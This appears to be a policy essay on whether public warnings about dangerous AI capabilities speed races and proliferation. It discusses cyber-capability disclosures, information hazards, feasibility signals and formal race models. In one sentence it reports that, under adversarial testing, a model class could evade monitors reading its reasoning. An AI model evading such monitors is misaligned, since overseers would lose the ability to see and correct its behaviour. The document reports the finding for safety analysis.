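# Does Publicizing Dangerous AI Capabilities Speed Up Races and Proliferation?

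## What a public warning reveals, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them for dangerous abilities before release. If a company finds one, it can tell the public, tell only a government or the people who would have to defend against it, or tell nobody. Telling the public is controversial because other developers can read the announcement and may hurry to match the ability, which may then spread to people who will misuse it.

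On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. Its staff had reached that conclusion only the night before. In the announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was going public to be transparent with the public and security specialists about "this potential shift in capabilities". It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) cites a White House official who said that OpenAI had also voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

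Every competitor of OpenAI could read that post, and so could anyone who might want to steal the model. Readers also had some reason to question OpenAI's motive. The company sells AI tools for defending computer networks, and Fortune (2026) reported that it regards those sales as a critical source of revenue, so a warning about Astra was also product news. OpenAI's chief executive had raised the same suspicion about a rival when he called Anthropic's April announcement of its Mythos Preview model "fear-based marketing", according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026).

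The case against publishing is that competitors who doubted any model could have such a capability will doubt it less, and may bring a training run forward or skimp on tests. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would also learn whose computers hold something worth stealing. Even fairly routine disclosures can raise worries about racing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) favours more openness about how companies use their own models, but cautions that developers might start to race if they saw a competitor suddenly give more computing power to internal AI research.

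One reply is that secrets of this kind seldom last. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If two companies can do that within months of each other, silence from either one does little good. Computer security specialists have long held a similar view. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, point out that an attacker can find a flaw whether or not anyone publishes it. They grant that hiding how a system works makes an attacker's job harder, but object to relying on it. Their argument applies well to software flaws that an AI model finds, because attackers can examine the same software, but less well to the model itself, which sits on the developer's servers where outsiders cannot probe it.

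Defenders also need notice, and there are too many of them to brief every one in secret. On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

The remaining reply is that if only officials know about a danger, nobody outside government can question their response. When OpenAI made its announcement about Astra, the US administration was still working out how to evaluate models before release, and Axios reported that companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would do it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for mandatory reporting to governments, since a developer could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous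 model before officials knew it existed. A private report would meet that concern. The case for telling everyone also depends on the premise that officials use such knowledge better when voters, courts and the press can watch them.

### How developers come by such findings

A *dangerous capability finding* is evidence that an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as finding exploitable software flaws at scale. Developers mostly get this evidence by testing a model before release and comparing the results with a threshold they set in advance. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from an international conference, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe such thresholds as triggering specific action once a measured risk crosses them. They think developers may find it in their own interest to share well-defined thresholds, even with competitors.

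Under the thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

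OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describes the tests that led the company to conclude that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On this version, Astra gained the ability to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the host computer when the browser opened a single file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Giving notice early, in August,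 therefore meant making the announcement 25 days before the company was sure.

Findings like these usually appear in a *system card*, the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Some developers also publish risk reports, which weigh the dangers and the safeguards together. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a different danger: under adversarial testing, models of this class could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. A *public warning* is an announcement of a dangerous capability finding that anyone can read, including rivals. A *confidential report* is the same finding given only to a government or to selected defenders. OpenAI used both for what it learned from Astra. It announced the hacking ability publicly and began disclosing the two new flaws to the software's maintainers.

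### What readers can learn

An announcement can reveal that something is possible (its *existence*), how to do it (its *method*), what it costs, when someone achieved it and who has it. Developers can release some of these facts and hold back others, as the Astra posts and the cryptography statement show.

| | Astra, August and September 2026 | Cryptography, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Possible on 7 August, confirmed on 1 September | Weaknesses in some internet cryptography, no algorithms named |
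| Method | Test results, but no training recipe or attack code | Only that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics |
| Cost | Far fewer output tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing |
| Date | Tests from "the past few days" | "Recent months", exact timeline secret |
| Holder | OpenAI | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |

The cost of running a model depends roughly on how many tokens, or chunks of text, it reads and writes. A competitor that reads *Path to Astra* learns that the ability does not require heavy spending each time someone uses the model. Defenders can use that fact too, since cheap attacks are likely to be more numerous.

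Reassurances can also reveal information. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards (cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers) and are unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, a branch of mathematics that cryptographers use. Both statements keep people from panicking about the wrong thing, but they also help specialists rule out places to look for the weaknesses.

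Four audiences want different things from such an announcement. Rivals want to know whether the capability exists, what it costs and how far behind they are. Attackers most want the method or, failing that, the name of the company to break into. Defenders need to know what is at risk and how soon, and usually have little use for training details. Citizens need enough information to judge whether the company and the government are acting responsibly. These audiences overlap. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and both signed the August letter urging better defences.

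### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general problem its name. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and four of his types matter most for warnings about AI:

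- A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An *idea hazard* needs only the general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable developer can work out the rest.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something people could already have known. If a country talks constantly about defending itself against viral attacks, an enemy may conclude that viruses are worth a look.
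- A *template hazard* comes from an example that others imitate, as when a firm copies the way a competitor organises its work.

Attack code in a system card would be a data hazard. The bare news that a model can break into hardened systems is an idea hazard, and the cryptography statement is at least partly an attention hazard, because it gives mathematicians with bad intentions a reason to re-examine systems they had thought were sound. Ding builds on another of Bostrom's categories, the *signaling hazard*, in which the act of communicating reveals something about the sender. Advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often than less advanced ones do, so a rival can read a warning as a hint about how far ahead its author is, even if the author publishes nothing about performance.

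None of this shows that publishing is a mistake. Bostrom leaves aside how common and serious these harms are, and how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

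### Races and proliferation

Critics of public warnings tend to fear two distinct outcomes, races and proliferation. A *race* is competition in which developers give up caution to develop a capability sooner. *Proliferation* is the spread of a capability to more actors by any route, including theft, imitation, independent discovery or a model that anyone can download.

A race can happen without much proliferation. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider a future in which the US government runs a single national project and tries to beat other countries to advanced AI. They list "limited proliferation" among its advantages and "arms race" among its drawbacks, and rate the risk of misuse as low and the risk of war as high. If companies instead keep developing AI with little regulation, they expect both racing and proliferation, and rate the risk of misuse as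 high. These ratings are their own judgments.

Proliferation could also happen without a race. If a thief copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and sold them to extortion gangs, more people could attack a hospital even though no developer had sped up or dropped a safety test.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Keeping the method secret and guarding the weights slow proliferation, but they do little to calm a rival that has just learned it is behind. Such a rival may respond with *pursuit*, bringing forward or enlarging its own effort after a warning. Pursuit becomes a race only if the rival also gives up caution. A familiar argument for giving it up is that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back an earlier commitment to pause training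 models it could not adequately control, and according to Axios, its revised policy includes this argument.

### Compared with what?

This debate depends almost entirely on what would have happened without the warning. If OpenAI had said nothing on 7 August, rivals would still have learned about Astra's hacking ability on 3 September, when the company released the model and stated in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. If the release date would have been the same either way, the August warning gave rivals 27 days' extra notice.

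More generally, suppose a rival learns of a capability at time *w* if there is a public warning and at time *s* if there is not. The harm that publicity does through that rival depends on what the rival can do in the interval *s* − *w*. Treating every warning as the loss of a permanent secret assumes that *s* is infinite, which it almost never is. The benefits are limited in the same way, since defenders who would have heard about Astra at its release also gained only 27 days. Whether those days helped them more than they helped OpenAI's competitors depends on how fast each could act.

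For the cryptographic weaknesses, *s* is much harder to estimate. The two companies observed that "American labs are not the only research labs", and their separate discoveries suggest that another developer with comparable models would find the weaknesses fairly soon. The discoveries are weaker evidence about a developer whose models are a year behind. Any serious defence would also have been hard to mount in complete silence. Both companies moved the deadline for replacing their own vulnerable cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and the US government urged everyone else to hurry too. Specialists who saw this without an explanation would probably have guessed the reason.

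If a confidential report does not leak, the defenders who receive it learn at *w*, while rivals still learn at *s*. Everyone else also has to wait until *s*, so the report's value depends heavily on how many of the people who need to act receive it.

Rivals' actions after a warning also need to be compared with a baseline. A competitor that starts a large training run the week after a warning may have planned it for months. Ding argues that before counting such a move as pursuit, analysts should check its date against the competitor's earlier plans for computing and deployment, and should exclude steps that only give defenders more access. Companies rarely publish those plans, so outsiders usually cannot check them.

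## How news that something can be done leads others to try it

A developer that hears of a competitor's success learns at least that success is possible. Such news is a *feasibility signal*, meaning it raises a rival's estimate of the chance that an attempt will succeed. A rival that had serious doubts may start work, or resume work it had dropped, while one that was already sure learns very little. Simple arithmetic shows how large this difference can be.

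### When a rival gives up

Suppose a rival is considering a project that may be impossible. It puts the probability that the project is feasible at *p*. If the project is feasible, success comes at random at a rate of *r* a year, so with *r* = 1 the average wait is one year. Success is worth *V* and ends the project. Trying costs *c* a year.

Every month without success counts against the project, because a feasible project might have succeeded by now and an impossible one could not have. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the rival's belief after *t* fruitless years:

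*p*(*t*) = *p* e^(−*rt*) / (*p* e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*)

The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance that the project is feasible divided by the chance that it isn't. Each year of failure multiplies the odds by e^(−*r*), which is about 0.37 when *r* = 1.

A rival that keeps trying expects to gain *p* × *r* × *V* a year and spends *c* a year, so it quits when *p* falls to the point where *prV* = *c*. It has no reason to continue past that point in the hope of an encouraging result, because the only encouraging result its own work can produce is success, which *prV* already includes.

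If *p* starts at 0.5, with *r* = 1, *V* = 10 and *c* = 2 (money in billions of dollars), the rival quits when *p* falls to 0.2. The odds it gives the project of being feasible have to fall from 1 to 0.25, which takes ln 4, or about 1.4 years. If the project is feasible, the rival has a 25% chance of quitting before it finds that out.

If a competitor then credibly announces that it has succeeded, the rival's *p* rises to 1 and stays there. The rival now attributes further failures to bad luck. Its expected gain is $10 billion a year against a cost of $2 billion, so it keeps trying, or resumes if it had already quit.

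A rival that starts at *p* = 0.95 would behave much the same with or without the announcement. Its odds start at 19, so it would quit only after 4.3 years of failure, and a feasible project would almost certainly have succeeded by then. The last column of the table shows how much the rival gains, on average, from hearing the news at the outset when the project is feasible.

| Starting belief | Time before quitting | Chance of missing a feasible project | Worth of the news |
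|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never starts | 100% | $8 billion |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 25% | $2 billion |
| 0.95 | 4.3 years | 1.3% | $0.1 billion |

Most news is less conclusive than this. Suppose a rival hears a rumor that is four times as likely to circulate if the project is feasible as if it isn't. The rumor multiplies the odds of feasibility by four, so a rival that put the probability at 0.5 raises it to 0.8 and keeps trying for 2.8 years instead of 1.4. A rival that started at 0.95 would also keep trying for up to 1.4 years longer, but it would hardly ever need the extra time.

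### What economists add

The arithmetic above is a simplified version of economic models of research and development (R&D) in which firms don't know how likely they are to succeed. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied how a firm in a race with several stages reacts when its competitor completes one of them. The firm is now further behind, so it is less likely to win. But it has also learned that the work may be easier than it feared, or in Choi's words, "If you can do that, why not me?" Earlier models included only the discouraging effect, and in some of them a firm dropped out as soon as its competitor took a small lead. In Choi's model, the firm may speed up instead, which Choi suggests could help explain why firms sometimes shelve an innovation.

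If coming second is worth less than *V*, the announcement strengthens the rival's incentive only if second place is worth more than *p* × *V*. In the example, that means more than $5 billion for the rival at 0.5 and more than $9.5 billion for the rival at 0.95, so the news may well discourage a rival that was already convinced. That rival will still carry on as long as second place is worth more than the $2 billion a year it costs to try.

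In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms choose how much to spend. As time passes without success, they grow pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. Hussain, in *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, points out that they leave at a definite date only because that model includes a fixed running cost, as the example here does. Without one, a firm keeps cutting its research but never quite stops. In Hussain's own model, a firm's research intensity is the level it would choose if certain, multiplied by its current belief. By that rule, news that removed all doubt would double the effort of a rival whose belief was 0.5 and add about 5% to the effort of one whose belief was 0.95. So the main result doesn't depend on whether rivals quit or only slow down.

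Firms in these models also learn from each other's failures. If two identical firms can each see that the other has tried without success, their odds fall twice as fast, and in the example both quit after about 0.7 years. This requires that a successful firm would announce its success. Where successful developers often keep quiet, a competitor can't tell whether a silent rival has failed, so it has less reason to quit.

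A false announcement can set off the same rush as a true one. Hussain gives the example of cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two scientists at the University of Utah, announced that they had apparently produced energy by fusion at room temperature. They had done a single experiment and had not checked it, because they feared a competing team would get there first. A flood of attempts to repeat the experiment followed, but most failed and research tapered off.

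### The Navier-Stokes rumor

In September 2026 a rumor set off an effort that cost millions of dollars and solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time.

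The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related questions, using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, by 22 August they had a proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and had checked it in the proof-checking language Lean. Their proof was for the "forced" version, in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They kept it private while they worked on a more readable write-up.

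OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what happened next:

- On 28 August OpenAI began training a new internal model, which soon did far better than its predecessors on mathematics.
- On Tuesday 1 September its researchers heard rumors that someone had resolved two Millennium Prize Problems. They launched an effort on all the open ones the same day, along with some easier problems.
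- They gave different versions of the Navier-Stokes problem to separate groups of AI agents. Some groups tried to prove that solutions always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can blow up.
- After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled the Euler question for fluids with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier-Stokes and gave them the Euler result to build on.
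- On Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof that a smoothly forced fluid can blow up. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed the motive in nearly the same words as Choi. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes him as saying, "We were curious if ours could do it too." Sébastien Bubeck, one of the OpenAI researchers, put the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the agents' output on all the problems together would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

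The rumor was partly wrong, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved any Millennium problem. They had the forced Euler result and an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier-Stokes. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck was surprised to learn this when the two sides talked, after OpenAI had finished its own proof. OpenAI had set out to match an achievement that nobody had yet managed, and it succeeded anyway because the problem happened to be solvable.

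The rumor clearly determined when OpenAI began the attempt, but it may have brought it forward by only days or weeks. OpenAI also cites the sudden improvement in its new model as a reason for the effort, and a company with a much stronger model would probably have tried it on famous open problems before long. The rumor does not explain why OpenAI put so much into Navier-Stokes in particular. The company made that choice after its own agents had solved the Euler question, which was much better evidence than anything it had heard.

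Buckmaster disputes how much OpenAI had learned by then. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports his allegation that the company found out about the pair's progress and adopted their method. It also reports that OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs, but its Euler proof did not. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI knew something about the method as well as the rumor that a solution existed, so the episode is much weaker evidence for the effect of knowing only that a solution exists.

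OpenAI denies this, saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The pair had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI at first said it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped to improve its models. The next day it said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way, in a statement quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. There is also an innocent explanation for the similarity, since both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already published, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The proof can therefore be explained without a leak, though this doesn't rule one out.

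So the episode is good evidence that a vague, partly false rumor can trigger a large effort within a day at a company that already has the resources. We can't tell from it how long OpenAI would otherwise have waited, or how far it would have got if it had known only that a solution existed. There is also a selection effect, because companies that chase a rumor and find nothing have little reason to publish that. OpenAI itself reported no solution to any of the other Millennium problems it tried that week.

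The leak also led Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish earlier than they had planned. They published about 12 hours before OpenAI, and Buckmaster apologized for the quality of one of their papers, calling it "AI slop".

Willison suggests that the same thing is already happening in computer security. An earlier post, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026), passes on a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language. Within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion, a website was receiving probes for the flaw the patch was meant to fix. The post's title overstates the case a little, since a patch shows where the flaw is and often what kind of flaw it is. But the report does suggest that attackers may need little information about the method when software agents can do the rest of the search.

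### Stalin's decision of August 1945

Hiroshima is the usual historical example of a feasibility signal. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on the city on 6 August 1945. Two weeks later, on 20 August, the State Defense Committee (1945), the Soviet war cabinet chaired by Stalin, set up a Special Committee to build a Soviet bomb, under Lavrentii Beria, who also oversaw the secret police. According to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, Stalin decided after Hiroshima to make the bomb a high-priority industrial effort, and its workforce in the late 1940s numbered in the hundreds of thousands, including construction workers.

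Soviet leaders knew for years before August 1945 that others were trying to build a bomb. According to Carnegie Corporation (1995), an agent in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to make one. The physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and concluded that the work had become secret. The State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume research on fission and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. Restricted Data's *Rare Photos of the Soviet Bomb Project* (2012) describes a February 1945 report to Beria on progress abroad, which predicted that the United States would produce a bomb. Still, the Soviet effort before August 1945 was small, according to *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

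One possible reason Hiroshima changed that, when spies had already reported so much, is that Stalin and Beria had not fully believed the reports. Agents can be mistaken, or an enemy can feed them false information, but nobody could fake the destruction of a city. In the model's terms, years of secret reports may have left *p* well below 1, and Hiroshima then raised it to 1.

Other things also changed that summer. Stalin saw the bombing as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to deny it gains in the Far East and give the Americans the upper hand in the postwar settlement. That made a Soviet bomb more valuable to him, raising *V* rather than *p*. The war with Germany had also ended in May. Goncharov, Komov and Stepanov note in *The Russian Nuclear Declassification Project* that the country's resources had until then gone entirely to winning it, so the cost of diverting them to a bomb had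 fallen. The changes in *p*, *V* and cost all favored a faster program, so the dates alone can't show how much each contributed. Hiroshima therefore doesn't show the effect of a bomb's existence alone. Soviet intelligence already had good evidence that a bomb was feasible, so the greater value and lower cost probably account for a good part of the change of pace.

Espionage mattered more for the method of building a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team who also worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had passed on key information about implosion, a way of detonating a bomb by squeezing its core. In 1946 the leaders of the Soviet project decided to copy the American designs as closely as possible. Goncharov and his co-authors say the stolen material made a very tight schedule possible, but stress that Soviet scientists still had to verify everything with their own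 experiments and calculations. The government wanted the first plutonium bomb ready for testing by 1 January 1948, but the test did not take place until 29 August 1949. The Soviet Union took four years even though it knew a bomb was possible and had a stolen design.

The Soviet project also had a source that the Americans made public. A few days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the United States had made the bomb. The report probably had little to do with Stalin's decree, since it came out little more than a week earlier and he had plenty of other reasons to sign, but it could help with the work that followed. *Restricted Data* explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted to protect the technical details but not the general facts, such as which ways of producing bomb material had worked, because he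 thought others would easily learn those from the newspapers. Critics objected at the time that the general facts were enough to guide others, who would then discover the details themselves. If they were right, the report raised *r*, the rate at which a Soviet effort could expect to succeed, by helping it avoid methods that wouldn't work.

Soviet translators read the report closely. The American edition of September 1945 left out a sentence from the first printing, about an unforeseen effect that had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford from working. The sentence is in the Russian translation, so deleting it after publication did not keep it from the Soviets. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist who compared the texts in 1948, concluded that someone on the Soviet side had gone through the editions in great detail. A reader of Restricted Data later found the same sentence in the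 British edition of 1945, so the translators may have found it without much searching.

### Two cases with some method attached

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which worked through a long chain of reasoning before answering. OpenAI hid the full reasoning from users, but said that it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that the model's scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and published the model's weights and an account of its method. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

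Four months is fast, but DeepSeek was building on earlier work. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out, it published a paper on mathematical reasoning that described the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek could have learned from o1 that its existing research was worth much more computing power. That would be a real effect of OpenAI's announcement, but a smaller one than you would infer from the dates alone.

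In April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote a memo about biological and chemical weapons to Muhammad Atef, the group's military chief. He said they had become aware of these weapons only when their enemies drew attention to them by repeatedly warning how easily people could make them from available materials. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fell in 2001, and published it in *The Atlantic* in 2004.

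This is about as direct as evidence on motive gets, and critics of public warnings have good reason to cite it, but it is one memo by a man trying to persuade a colleague to back a project. The existence of such weapons was already widely known. Four years earlier, newspapers around the world had covered the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo's release of nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Al-Zawahiri mainly concluded from the warnings that such weapons were cheap and easy to make, which was not true for al-Qaeda. The group recruited scientists and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, but as far as is publicly known it never produced a usable biological weapon. Officials' and experts' claims about how easy the weapons were to make were misleading, and may have done more to attract al-Qaeda than the mere existence of the weapons did.

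### When existence alone is worth much

Merely knowing that something can be done is most useful to a rival that doubted it and already has everything else it needs. On 1 September OpenAI had the model, the computers and the staff, and lacked only a reason to use them on the Millennium problems that day. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build an industry. Al-Qaeda had the desire and some money but lacked the skills, which news of feasibility would not have supplied.

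Whether a rival needs the method also depends on how easily it can test its attempts. Lean can check a mathematical proof in hours, and an attack on software either works or doesn't. A rival in such a field can try many approaches at once and keep whichever succeeds, so it can often do without the method. The method is worth far more when every attempt requires a reactor or a long training run. Suppose only one of ten possible routes works, and each takes a year to test. A rival testing them one at a time will need 5.5 years on average if it knows only that one of them works, but a single year if it knows which one.

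The news has to be specific enough to guide the search. "Two Millennium Prize problems" narrowed the search to a handful of questions that mathematicians had already stated exactly, and OpenAI had the resources to try them all. A claim that some model somewhere can do something alarming gives a rival very little to work on.

Finally, news of a success leads others to try only if coming second is worth the effort. A state that wants a weapon to deter an enemy may gain nearly as much from building it second as from building it first. Mathematicians usually credit whoever proves a result first, but OpenAI believed that showing what its new model could do was worth millions of dollars, even when it thought it had lost the race to be first.

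These conditions suggest that OpenAI's strongest competitors learned little from its August announcement about Astra. They had seen the company's previous model reach the level just below Critical, and were presumably planning larger models of their own that they expected to be better at hacking, so they were close to the rival at 0.95. Less advanced developers may have had more doubts before the news, but fewer of them had the computing power to act on it. Merely learning that a result exists could reveal much more in a field where specialists had stopped expecting one, which is one reason the cryptographic findings of late 2026 were harder to announce safely.

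## Whether knowing rivals' progress makes a race more dangerous

Even rivals that already expected some model to reach the Critical level probably learned from the August post how close OpenAI was to having one. Researchers have used several formal models to study whether such knowledge makes developers more careless. The results depend mostly on how much a small lead matters.

### When the best score always wins

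*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report, 2013; published in *AI & Society*, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability level between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score always wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone.

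A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 3, a team with maximum capability can take every precaution and still beat any rival with a capability below 2, however reckless the rival is.

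Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. They do this under three conditions. With *no information*, teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. With *private information*, each team knows only its own. With *public information*, every team knows everyone's. One of their comparisons has two teams with an enmity of 1, for which their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

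| Maximum capability, μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 16% |

At μ = 3, letting the teams see each other's capability doubles the risk. To see why, suppose both teams know that one of them leads by 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the laggard could win by cutting its own to just under 0.3. The laggard would then have a nearly 30% chance of success, which it prefers to losing because a rival's success is worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4. The laggard could then win only by giving up all precautions, which would make disaster certain. So the leader wins, with a 60% chance of causing a disaster. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to 1, so a leader that is barely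 ahead takes hardly any precautions.

With private information, a team takes large risks only if its own capability is low. Such a team can win only if its rival's capability is also low, which doesn't happen often. At μ = 3, the winner runs a risk of more than 50% in 11% of races. With public information, the winner runs that much risk whenever the two capabilities are within 0.5 of each other, which happens in 31% of races. Doubling μ to 6 lowers the share of such races to 3% with private information, but only to 16% with public information.

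A team that doesn't know even its own capability has the least reason to take risks. It can't tell whether dropping a precaution would change who wins, and if it would have won anyway, dropping the precaution adds danger without any benefit.

Even in this model, public information is sometimes safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the formulas give a 42% risk with public information and 56% with private. Armstrong and colleagues note this exception and suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and capability matters little. They also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams would need for an agreement.

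### Adding luck

The assumption that the best score always wins does a lot of the work here. In the example above, the leader cut its safety from 0.7 to 0.4 because any lower score for the laggard meant certain defeat. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but let the weaker side win sometimes. Two states compete to build a dangerous new military technology. Each state's performance, *k*, is its capability minus its safety, and the chance that state 1 wins is

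Pr(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

Economists call a formula like this a *contest success function*. Here *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. If *m* is 0, all competitors are equally likely to win, however well they perform. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

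Decisiveness matters most to two states that know they are exactly level. Suppose both have chosen a safety level *s*, and one of them considers reducing its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning would rise by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* times enmity. But it already had a half chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an average cost of ε/2. The gain and the cost balance when *s* = 2 / (*m* × enmity). If that comes to more than 1, both states choose complete safety. For an enmity of 0.9 this gives:

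| Decisiveness, *m* | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster if rivals know they are level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 10 | 73% | 78% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Public information therefore has two opposing effects. Rivals cut corners when they discover they are level, but they compete less when they discover they are far apart, because the leader can be careful and still stay ahead, and the laggard has little hope of catching up. Whether public information raises the overall risk depends on which effect is larger.

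In a highly decisive race, level rivals can cut corners so severely that the danger outweighs the benefit of public information. As decisiveness falls, they gain less from each precaution they drop, so they soon restore most of them. A weak state that can't see its rival's strength changes its behaviour much less. It keeps gambling, and it wins more often because luck now plays a bigger part. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below 6 and less dangerous when *m* is above 6. They also prove that having no information is never more dangerous than having private information.

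Even when decisiveness is high, publicity is harmful only if capability matters enough. At μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the formulas for a race without luck put the risk at just under 50% whether information is private or public. Publicity adds a lot of danger to such a race at higher values of μ, such as the 3 in the earlier comparison.

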